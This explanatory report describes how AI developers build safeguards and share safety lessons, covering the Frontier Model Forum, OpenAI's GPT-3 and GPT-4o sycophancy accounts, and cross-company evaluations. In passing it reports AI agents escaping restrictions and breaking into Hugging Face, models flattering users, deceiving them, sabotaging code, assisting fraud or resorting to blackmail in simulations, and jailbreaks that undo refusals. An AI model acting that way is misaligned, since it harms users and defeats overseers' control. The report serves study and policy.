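# How Safety Lessons from One AI Product Become Industry Guidelines and Combined Safeguards

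## Product safeguards, shared guidelines and the people who write them

A safeguard is any measure that makes a harmful outcome less likely. An AI developer can train a language model to decline certain requests, or filter what the model writes. Other safeguards are outside the AI product. A company that makes DNA to order can check what its customers want, and a hospital can install security updates on time.

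A company that restricts one of its AI products learns which kinds of misuse occur, which limits hold, and how many legitimate users the limits hinder. Such a finding about one product is a product-level lesson. A practice that several companies write down and accept is a shared guideline, whether or not they are bound to follow it. Most of the activity in this field is voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found only a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some risk management practices into legal requirements.

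### Where a developer can stop a request

A developer has several chances to stop a chatbot from helping someone break into a hospital's computer network. The earliest comes months before the request, when the developer chooses the text the model will learn from and can filter out documents that explain attack methods. But a model that knows nothing about attacks is little help to anyone defending a network. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of six large AI companies, also warned that models can assemble a dangerous ability from harmless-looking material. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that filtering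 worked well and selectively on open-weight protein models, which are biological models whose parameters anyone can download. But the effects might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples.

Refusals come from a later stage of training. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, including polite refusals, and then adjusts it using ratings from people or another AI model. A newer method, safe-completion training, teaches the model to answer the harmless part of a question that could have both harmless and harmful uses, so the person asking about the hospital might learn how hospitals protect themselves but not how to get in. These methods change how the model behaves but don't remove what it knows. According to the Frontier Model Forum, someone who can retrain a model may undo its refusals with a few dozen examples, and rewording a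 request sometimes gets around them too. Developers who patch each gap as it appears risk making the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

Once the product is running, the developer can also verify users' identities and sort them into tiers, so that a vetted security professional gets a version with fewer refusals than a stranger with a new account. Vetting has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that people fake credentials or change jobs, and that small organisations without the staff to pass a strict check lose access to something useful.

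The message itself then goes through a classifier, a model that flags or blocks forbidden kinds of input or output. An input classifier checks the question before the chatbot answers. An output classifier checks the answer while the chatbot is writing it and can cut it off partway. The quickest way to build a classifier is to instruct a general language model to answer yes or no when asked whether a text is harmful, but running it on every message takes a lot of computation. A classifier that the developer trains for the job takes longer to build but needs less computation to run. A linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the chatbot's internal calculations instead of the text, needs even less, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the chatbot's model.

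Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are custom-trained. The company wrote rules on permitted and forbidden content, generated examples from the rules, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The Frontier Model Forum says the classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find universal jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that defeat a model's restrictions across many topics.

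The wording of a cybersecurity request often reveals little about intent, because a hospital's security staff ask much the same questions as an intruder. Developers therefore look for other clues, such as who the user is and what the target is, and they monitor accounts over time. People can review unclear cases. At Microsoft, for example, authorised employees review content from the company's Azure OpenAI Service when the automatic classifier has flagged it without enough confidence. Human review is slow, and reviewers may read content that the user thought was private. If developers confirm the suspicion, they can block the answer, end the session or, in severe cases, contact the police.

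All of these safeguards are based on the company's usage policy, which lists what users may not do. The policy blocks nothing by itself, but the people who train the classifiers use it to decide what the classifiers should look for, and reviewers use it to decide whether there are grounds for closing an account.

### Five groups, three levels

The Frontier Model Forum sorted such measures into five groups in 2025. Its 2026 cyber report kept the groups and added three levels at which a safeguard can work: the model, the system around the model, and society.

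| Group | Level | What the developer does | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Model | Filters training data, or tries to remove knowledge afterwards | Further training, or material that a user pastes into the conversation, can restore the knowledge |
| Behavioural alignment | Model | Trains the model to refuse or to answer safely | Rewording and retraining can defeat it |
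| Detection and intervention | System | Runs classifiers, probes, account monitoring and human review | Misses projects that a user splits into innocent-looking parts, and flags some honest users |
| Access control | System | Verifies users, releases a model in stages, limits what the model can reach | Vetting is hard to do well for large numbers of people |
| Ecosystem support | Societal | Shares threat information, helps defenders find and repair flaws | May reach only organisations with the means to use it |

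The groups don't contribute equally in practice. For cyber misuse, the Frontier Model Forum describes capability limitation beyond the filtering stage as largely experimental, so developers rely mostly on refusals, detection and access control. In the last row, the developer has only a supporting role, since it can tell a software maker about a flaw but somebody else has to repair it.

The FMF's members wrote this inventory about their own practices, and it does not rank the measures or prescribe a combination. It is good evidence of what large developers do, but not of whether the measures work. Bengio and colleagues offer better evidence on that question. They cite one public exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they found that the success rate of attacks had been falling but was still relatively high. The usual advice is therefore to practise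 defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can fail without harm following. Extra safeguards add less protection if they fail on the same requests as the others.

### Lesson, guideline, standard, law

One weakness in the table is that a classifier that judges each message separately may never flag a person who spreads a forbidden project over many small questions. A company might notice this in its own chatbot's records and begin to monitor each account over several hours. That lesson holds for its own product, with its users and logs, but may not hold for any other. A service that people use without an account, for example, has much less to monitor.

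The same idea already exists as a shared guideline. The Frontier Model Forum includes abuse monitoring among its cyber safeguards and gives the example of a user who makes many queries in an hour about increasingly specific attack techniques. The guideline doesn't set a threshold for the number of queries or a limit on how many innocent security researchers the monitoring may flag, so a company could do little and still truthfully say that it monitors for abuse.

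A standard is a guideline precise enough for an outsider to check whether a company meets it. For example, a standard might require an outside tester to stage 100 misuse campaigns, and the company's monitoring to flag at least 90 of them within a day while disturbing no more than one in a thousand ordinary accounts. These numbers are only illustrative, and agreeing on real ones would be hard. Companies have not yet agreed on what some of their terms mean. Several promise extra protection once a model gives attackers "significant" help, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that each developer must still judge what that means. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to mandate requirements.

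A law adds consequences. A statute could require every large developer to monitor accounts, with a named regulator and a fine for failing to comply. The requirement could be binding without being precise, since the statute could state it in vague terms and leave the detail to a standard.

In September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers independent audits and internal controls. The commitment is not law, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the outcome as continued self-regulation. The Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that several developers had accepted by early December, are even broader. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported that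 they include "a human-centred approach" to AI, and it is difficult to see how a company could fail a test of that commitment.

### Who writes the rules

AI developers write the first drafts of shared guidelines in their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia, the Korean firm Naver and G42 of Abu Dhabi. These policies, also called frontier AI frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what protections those capabilities trigger.

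Some of these competitors share what they learn through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The FMF's *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, as well as comments on US government agencies' drafts. Members also use the FMF to share information about threats.

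Government institutes test AI models and give advice. The UK AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, examines leading models before their release, but it relies on companies' consent because it has no legal power to compel access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Its American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Both institutes belong to an international network of ten members, which completed its first guidance on best practice in July (AI Security Institute, *International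 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

Standards bodies turn practices into written standards that outsiders can test against. The main public one in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was seeking comments on an outline standard for AI testing in 2025. A private one may follow. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the three companies want a self-regulator modeled on the one for US brokerage firms. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify auditors. As of late September, it was still unclear what it could do to a company that ignored it.

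Legislators can make any of this compulsory, but so far they have mostly not done so. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system.

### From the chat window to the hospital

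Every safeguard inside the chatbot acts on words or code, and the injury happens somewhere else. The sequence of steps from the use of an AI product to an injury in the world is a harm pathway. Security specialists have long drawn such sequences for cyberattacks under the name "kill chain", and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to do the same for AI misuse, looking for the steps where an attacker would most need help. For the hospital, a simple version runs like this:

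1. A person asks a model for help finding a weakness in a program that hospitals use.
2. The model answers.
3. The person turns the answer into a working tool.
4. The person finds a hospital that has not installed the latest security update, and gets in.
5. The intrusion spreads from one machine to the system that holds patient records.
6. The records become unusable, the hospital postpones operations, and patients come to harm.

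The developer controls the first two steps and may see part of the third if the person comes back with questions. After that its classifiers have no messages to check, and weeks may go by before anyone at the hospital notices a problem. The software maker that repairs the flaw, the technician who installs the repair and whoever keeps the backups can still prevent the injury, but none of them work for the developer. Biological misuse follows a similar sequence, with a DNA supplier somewhere in the middle.

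AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, could increase the share of the pathway that a developer can observe. If an agent performs the intrusion as well as the planning, the developer hosting it can in principle also watch steps four and five.

That advantage disappears when the person uses a different model. Someone refused by one chatbot can try a competitor's, or download an open-weight model and run it where no company sees the questions. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A refusal by the most advanced product may therefore delay a determined person only until open models catch up, unless something later in the chain improves first. Bengio and colleagues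 note that once a developer has released a model's parameters, it cannot recall them or ensure that anyone adopts a corrected version.

A person can also get the plan from one product and the code from another, so neither company sees a project that looks especially alarming. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem across the whole supply chain, where data and cloud providers, developers and the sites that host models share little information, which makes it hard for anyone to tell which risks matter most.

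Two practical questions remain. When one company learns something from restricting a product, how does that lesson reach other companies whose products could do the same damage? And how much protection do the safeguards along a harm pathway give together when they belong to a chatbot developer, a software maker, a DNA supplier and a hospital, none of which can test the whole chain?

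## How a company draws a general lesson from one product

Before competitors can use a lesson from one company's product, somebody has to work out what the lesson is. A company may know that its own filter missed something, but when it says other developers should guard against the same thing, it is making a claim about products it has never run.

Suppose a company finds that customers are using its language model to write spam. It could get from there to a general rule in five steps:

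1. **Observe.** The company counts the spam and finds that most of it comes from accounts less than a day old.
2. **Find the cause.** New customers can generate unlimited text, cheaply enough for spam to pay.
3. **Separate what depends on the product from what does not.** The sign-up page and the price belong to this company. Cheap text in bulk is useful to spammers whoever sells it.
4. **Restate the rule.** "Fix our sign-up page" becomes "limit how much text an unknown customer can generate".
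5. **Test the rule on another product.** A competitor with different prices and customers tries the limit and counts its own spam.

The example is invented. The fifth step is the easiest to skip in practice, because it needs somebody else's product.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

OpenAI opened access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. It kept the model on its own servers, and outside developers sent text to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. OpenAI could therefore see and limit their requests and cut off customers.

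OpenAI's researchers had studied influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway the public with misleading content, and expected people to try writing malware with Codex, a model for computer code. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, some in ways it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common. Its examples include spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It gives no breakdown of the cases, so outsiders can't tell whether influence operations were rare or just less common than the company had feared.

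OpenAI capped the length of the text GPT-3 could produce because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then let a few customers generate longer text in a pilot and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. The company came to believe that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

OpenAI also had trouble measuring safety. Many public tests for language models used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those of real customers. Others measured a single narrow problem, such as bias about occupations, or grouped everything under "toxicity". Some left out material that OpenAI had linked to misuse, such as erotic content. The company wrote its own tests and trained its own classifiers, then used both to clean up the training text for later models.

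OpenAI also admitted mistakes. Because it had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, it had filtered toxic material out of the training text less strictly than it might have. It had been slower to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy.

### The joint recommendation of June 2022

Three months later OpenAI published *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint set of principles with Cohere and AI21 Labs, which also offered language models through APIs. It asks developers to prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and work with the people their models affect. Readers can compare most of its recommendations with events described in OpenAI's March report.

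| What the three companies recommended | What OpenAI had reported in March | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Publish usage rules that ban harms such as spam and fraud | Spam for medical products, and slow responses where no clear policy existed | Close |
| Enforce the rules with rate limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring | It used rate limits, quotas and reviews of customers' plans, and built content classifiers | Close, but without figures on how well each worked |
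| Evaluate models comprehensively | Public tests fitted real use poorly | Close, though the recommendation omits the reason |
| Reduce bias in training text and learn from human feedback | It had filtered GPT-3's training text too lightly, and customers much preferred models tuned to follow their intentions | Fairly close |
| Publish lessons about safety and misuse | It was doing so, and was exploring ways to share incident statistics | Close |
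| Treat the people who label data and review outputs well | A footnote on protecting labellers' mental health | Weak |
| Document weaknesses, such as insecure code | No incident described | Not shown |
| Bar uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics | No incident described | Not shown |
| Build diverse teams and seek broad input | No incident described | Not shown |

The last three items may still be good advice. A company doesn't need to wait for someone to be harmed before it rules out sorting people by race. But these items rest on general principle, so a competitor has no case from which to judge how much effort they deserve. The same is true of anything Cohere and AI21 Labs contributed, because the joint text mentions the companies' experience without describing it.

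The June principles leave out much of what was in the March report. The recommendation lists measures to adopt but doesn't mention length caps, which OpenAI had found ineffective, so a developer who read only the principles could have spent months working on such caps. The principles also don't specify how strict a rate limit should be or what monitoring should look for.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all issued statements of support but did not promise in them to follow the recommendations. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that the principles were rather abstract and unenforceable, even against the companies that had signed up to them.

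### Without the API

The three companies said they based their principles on models they offered through an API, but hoped the principles would also be useful for other kinds of release, such as open-sourcing a model or using it only inside a company. In March, OpenAI had been more cautious, writing that its lessons were most relevant to developers who also worked through an API and that only some of the discussion would apply to others.

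About half of the listed practices carry over to open-weight models. A developer can evaluate the model, choose the training text, use human feedback and document weaknesses before anyone downloads it. These steps arguably matter more than they do for a model offered through an API, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Training against harmful behaviour carries over less well, because users can undo it by retraining the model.

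Enforcement mostly fails when users download a model and run it themselves, because rate limits, application approval and monitoring all depend on users reaching the model through the company's servers. A developer can ban fraud in the licence, but it won't see when someone breaks that rule. It can also supply a content filter with the download, but the user can leave it switched off.

When a company uses an AI product internally, it can monitor its own staff as closely as it likes, so the enforcement tools work. But nobody outside the company sees the misuse, and the employees who write the rules may be the ones who want exceptions.

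### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-3 report covered almost two years of experience. OpenAI's other well-documented lesson came from four days in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

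OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company can reverse a release this way only when the model runs on its own servers.

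Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small group gets the new version and the company compares the results. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mainly with malicious users, but flattery harms users who have no bad intentions. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no release test for sycophancy.

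Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch noticed something the tests had missed. They said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't call it sycophancy, and some worried more about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the sycophancy. Late in a model's training, a developer scores its answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because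 it also measured whether users liked the answers.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim that the system prompt had also changed in ways that could have produced the flattery. If so, the lesson is partly about the instructions a company writes, as well as the feedback it trains on. OpenAI's quick fix on Sunday night is consistent with either explanation, because a new system prompt can counteract a habit that came from training.

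### Getting the rule to the right size

Much of this was specific to ChatGPT, including the mix of signals and the memory feature, which OpenAI said made the flattery worse in some cases. The underlying pressure was more general. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in 2023, had already found that both people and preference models, which stand in for human raters during training, sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. It concluded that sycophancy was a general behaviour of models trained on human feedback.

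A company could draw several rules from the incident. A rule against training on thumbs-up data would be too narrow, because a competitor without such buttons would learn nothing from it, and OpenAI says the signal is often useful. OpenAI already had a broader rule that models should not flatter people in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, but that was too broad to stop it from releasing the update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that it was concerning for a company to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

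A more useful version of the lesson might be to measure, before each release, how often the model gives way to a user who is wrong, and to hold the release if it does so too often. Any developer that trains on human approval could apply this test, and it helps enforce the written principle.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. The sycophancy tests are the easiest of these changes for other companies to adopt. Giving more weight to testers' impressions is sensible, but it would be hard for another company to copy exactly or for an outsider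 to check.

The detail of the second account also mattered. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first one "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) compared the second to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down. Competitors could learn much more from it than from an apology alone because it described how updates normally reach users and where the decision went wrong.

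### Turning a lesson into a test

A competitor can run a test without copying another company's training process or seeing its users' conversations. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the safeguards around the models relaxed to avoid interfering with the tests. Both companies published results in August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own models. The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one test. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make a model invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models refused less often and invented more facts.

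Anthropic's half of the evaluation included sycophancy. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had found it to some degree in every tested model except o3. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's results, describes models that first pushed back against a simulated user's delusional beliefs and later endorsed them. This happened most often with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. The fifth step had therefore worked for sycophancy, since the general lesson from the update OpenAI had been forced to withdraw in April also held for a competitor's model.

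The scores are less reliable as a ranking, because a test can be as tied to one product as the safeguard it examines. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave Claude troublesome prompts that people had found by probing particular OpenAI models. Those prompts expose the weaknesses of OpenAI's models and may miss Claude's, and OpenAI said that Claude's strong result was to be expected. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, and Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to score the conversations.

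A shared tool removes some of this. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, free software in which one AI model plays the user and invents the situation, the model under test responds, and another model judges the conversation. The first release, described in *Petri*, covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. By January 2026, when Anthropic published *Petri 2.0*, there were 181 scenarios. Two models took turns as the user, and judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored each of the 362 conversations per tested model, so the results no longer depended only on Claude.

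Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 tied for the best results, though Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote the tool used to test them. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. The scores are relative, because the absolute numbers depend on how many scenarios invite a given kind of misbehaviour.

Many capable models can also recognise a test and behave more cautiously during it. Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a classifier to reject implausible messages from the simulated user. These changes led to a median reduction of 47% in explicit signs that Claude models recognised a test. But they also hid the temptations so well that some models missed them, which left little evidence of how those models would act if they noticed.

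Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that other companies would see the results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute had already used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

Direct testing between competitors has been harder to repeat. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on another planned exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), the plan reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A tester learns where a rival's model fails and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A company that releases a model after a rival's written warning may also face far greater liability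 if something goes wrong. Both are plausible, but neither company has confirmed them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that the two companies were meanwhile expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

### When a lesson does not transfer

A lesson from one product is likely to hold for another if the same cause is present, the other company can apply the safeguard, and people use the two products in similar ways. The API case shows what happens when the other company can't apply the safeguard. It can be harder to notice when one of the other two conditions isn't met.

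Users differ between products and change over time. GPT-3's customers were largely developers building applications, so OpenAI could ask them what they planned to build. It makes little sense to ask that of hundreds of millions of chatbot users. OpenAI also found that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much a year earlier, so its old tests no longer quite matched how people used the product. Companies also need to draw separate lessons for teenage users.

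Most early tests of sycophancy used a single question or a short exchange, but a model that corrects a user's first mistake may still give in after the user insists several times. *SPINE* (2026) therefore runs conversations of up to 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the model's last reply.

Sycophancy can get worse in agents, because they often revise their work after feedback. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine, then contradicted each answer. All six became less accurate, by an average of 6.3 percentage points. That figure is doubtful, because Jittham also reports that models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points. The experiment also used older models and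 gave them no tools or plans to carry out. It is reasonable evidence that repeated feedback can make sycophancy worse, but weak evidence of how much worse it gets in a working agent.

More recent tests of agents support the same conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic reported substantial progress on earlier simulations in which models had resorted to blackmail. In new simulations, however, models from several developers still sabotaged code and assisted fraud, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Developers had improved the behaviour they knew how to test. The blog also lists an April finding that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so a good result for one agent may not hold for a group.

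A rule can also fit one incident too closely and cause the opposite problem. After the GPT-4o episode, for example, a rule telling a model to put accuracy first could lead it to neglect users' feelings. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressuring them, and scored sycophancy separately from whether the model responded properly to the user's feelings. In one example, a person believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good answer says the earth is round and acknowledges the humiliation.

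Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in to the user. When the researchers told them to put accuracy first, they stuck to the facts but became cold and dismissive. On a test that measured only sycophancy, this would have looked like a clear success. The results don't show how often models flatter people in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and preferred one that a DeepSeek model had already failed. The trade-off is still a good reason to measure a rule's side effects as well as its intended effect.

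### Revising early rules

Waiting for better evidence before companies recommend anything to one another also has a drawback. Researchers had described sycophancy as a general problem well before the GPT-4o update, and even a crude test might have given OpenAI's uneasy testers a number to weigh against the A/B results. The 2022 principles were vague, and the companies that wrote them expected them to change significantly, but they gave new developers a list of things to consider when few such lists existed.

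That is a fair defence of early rules if somebody does revise them. OpenAI changed its mind about length caps because it ran a pilot that could show they were not working. A company that adopted the caps and counted this as progress would have had no reason to look again. Revision is also easier for some products than others. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o's behaviour for everyone in a day, while the developer of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people switch.

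Shared rules have the added problem that no single company is responsible for them. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs said they would update their principles with the wider community over time, but the document set no review date and named nobody to carry out the review.

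## How safety lessons pass between competing companies

OpenAI published its accounts of GPT-3 and GPT-4o on its website, where any competitor could read them. A company can't sensibly publish a prompt that still defeats its safeguards, and it may not want to publish details of an accident that somebody could sue over. Companies need a more private way to share these lessons, and sometimes they won't share them unless the law requires it.

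### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as the same thing. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, mostly about risks that have not yet caused harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

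One event can involve all three. Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents has got into another company's server. The developer's security staff shut the agent down and phone the server's owner, which is incident response. If the law covers the event, the developer's lawyers file a report with the authority before the deadline. A month later, its researchers tell competitors which safeguard failed, so that the competitors can check their own.

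The table adds public disclosure to the FMF's comparison, because competitors also learn from what a company tells everyone.

| Channel | Who tells whom | What they pass on | When | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Developers tell one another, and sometimes researchers or governments | Attack methods, threats, early test results | Continuously | Voluntary |
| Incident reporting | A developer tells a designated authority | Notice that a qualifying event has occurred | Afterwards, within a set period | Usually legal |
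| Incident response | The developer's staff tell affected parties, outside specialists and, in serious cases, government agencies | Whatever helps to stop the damage | As soon as they discover the incident | Mostly the company's own plans, though reporting laws may also apply |
| Public disclosure | A developer tells everyone | An account of what went wrong | When the company chooses | Mostly voluntary |

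A lesson can fail to spread through any of these channels. An authority may receive a report and not tell other developers about it, and a competitor that learns of a jailbreak in confidence can't warn the public. The FMF also points out that an authority may lack the staff to act on the reports it receives.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all the FMF's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from their models. They had already tried something similar on a small scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on threats. The companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what a broader arrangement could cover.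 They settled on three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attempt and what signs it leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

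The members meant the agreement only for risks to national security and public safety, so a lesson about flattery, for example, would probably fall outside it. The FMF argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams that work on a particular risk and keeps them from being overwhelmed by information they can't use.

The agreement also limits how a recipient may use the information. The FMF lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems, improving safeguards, testing models, training models to close known safety gaps, planning for incidents, doing safety research, and writing internal safety policies. If one company shares prompts that get dangerous biological advice out of its model, the recipient may try them on its own model and train a classifier on them, but may not use them in a sales pitch about the first company's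 weaknesses.

Members exchange the material confidentially. The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not described the arrangements in detail.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported the first results. Its members had exchanged material ranging from collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that could have both harmless and harmful uses, and to build test sets for such answers. Private warnings can become shared guidelines in this way, although the FMF had not yet published the guidance. By May it reported concrete safety improvements across the member companies but gave no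 examples.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were using the FMF to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so the companies have a safety reason to stop this as well as a commercial one.

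Outsiders can verify very little of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three public documents about the agreement, and none gives the number of items shared, the companies that sent them or how long recipients took to fix anything. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a member has kept a serious flaw to itself. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the agreement was implemented and used. The FMF has since published the permitted uses, but not how much members have used the agreement.

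Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the FMF could publish the number of jailbreaks that members exchanged in a year, and the share that also worked on a recipient's model, without revealing the jailbreaks themselves. The second figure would be especially useful because it would show how often a lesson from one product applies to another.

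The agreement also covers only the FMF's six members. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, notes that neither SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, nor any startup belongs to the FMF. The Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models are not members either. The FMF plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

### What OpenAI has disclosed publicly

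Companies outside the FMF depend largely on what their competitors publish. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI afterwards set up a public page for cases in which its agents had misbehaved. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 cases by October 16.

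In early September, a group of outside researchers traced about 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki to AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for disclosing future cases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it citizen reporting when members of the public, journalists or watchdog groups report an incident. Such reporting doesn't need the company's consent, but it works only when the agents leave traces that outsiders can find.

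OpenAI published its procedure on September 16. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, typically those involving other organisations, take longer. An employee who thinks a case should be public and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

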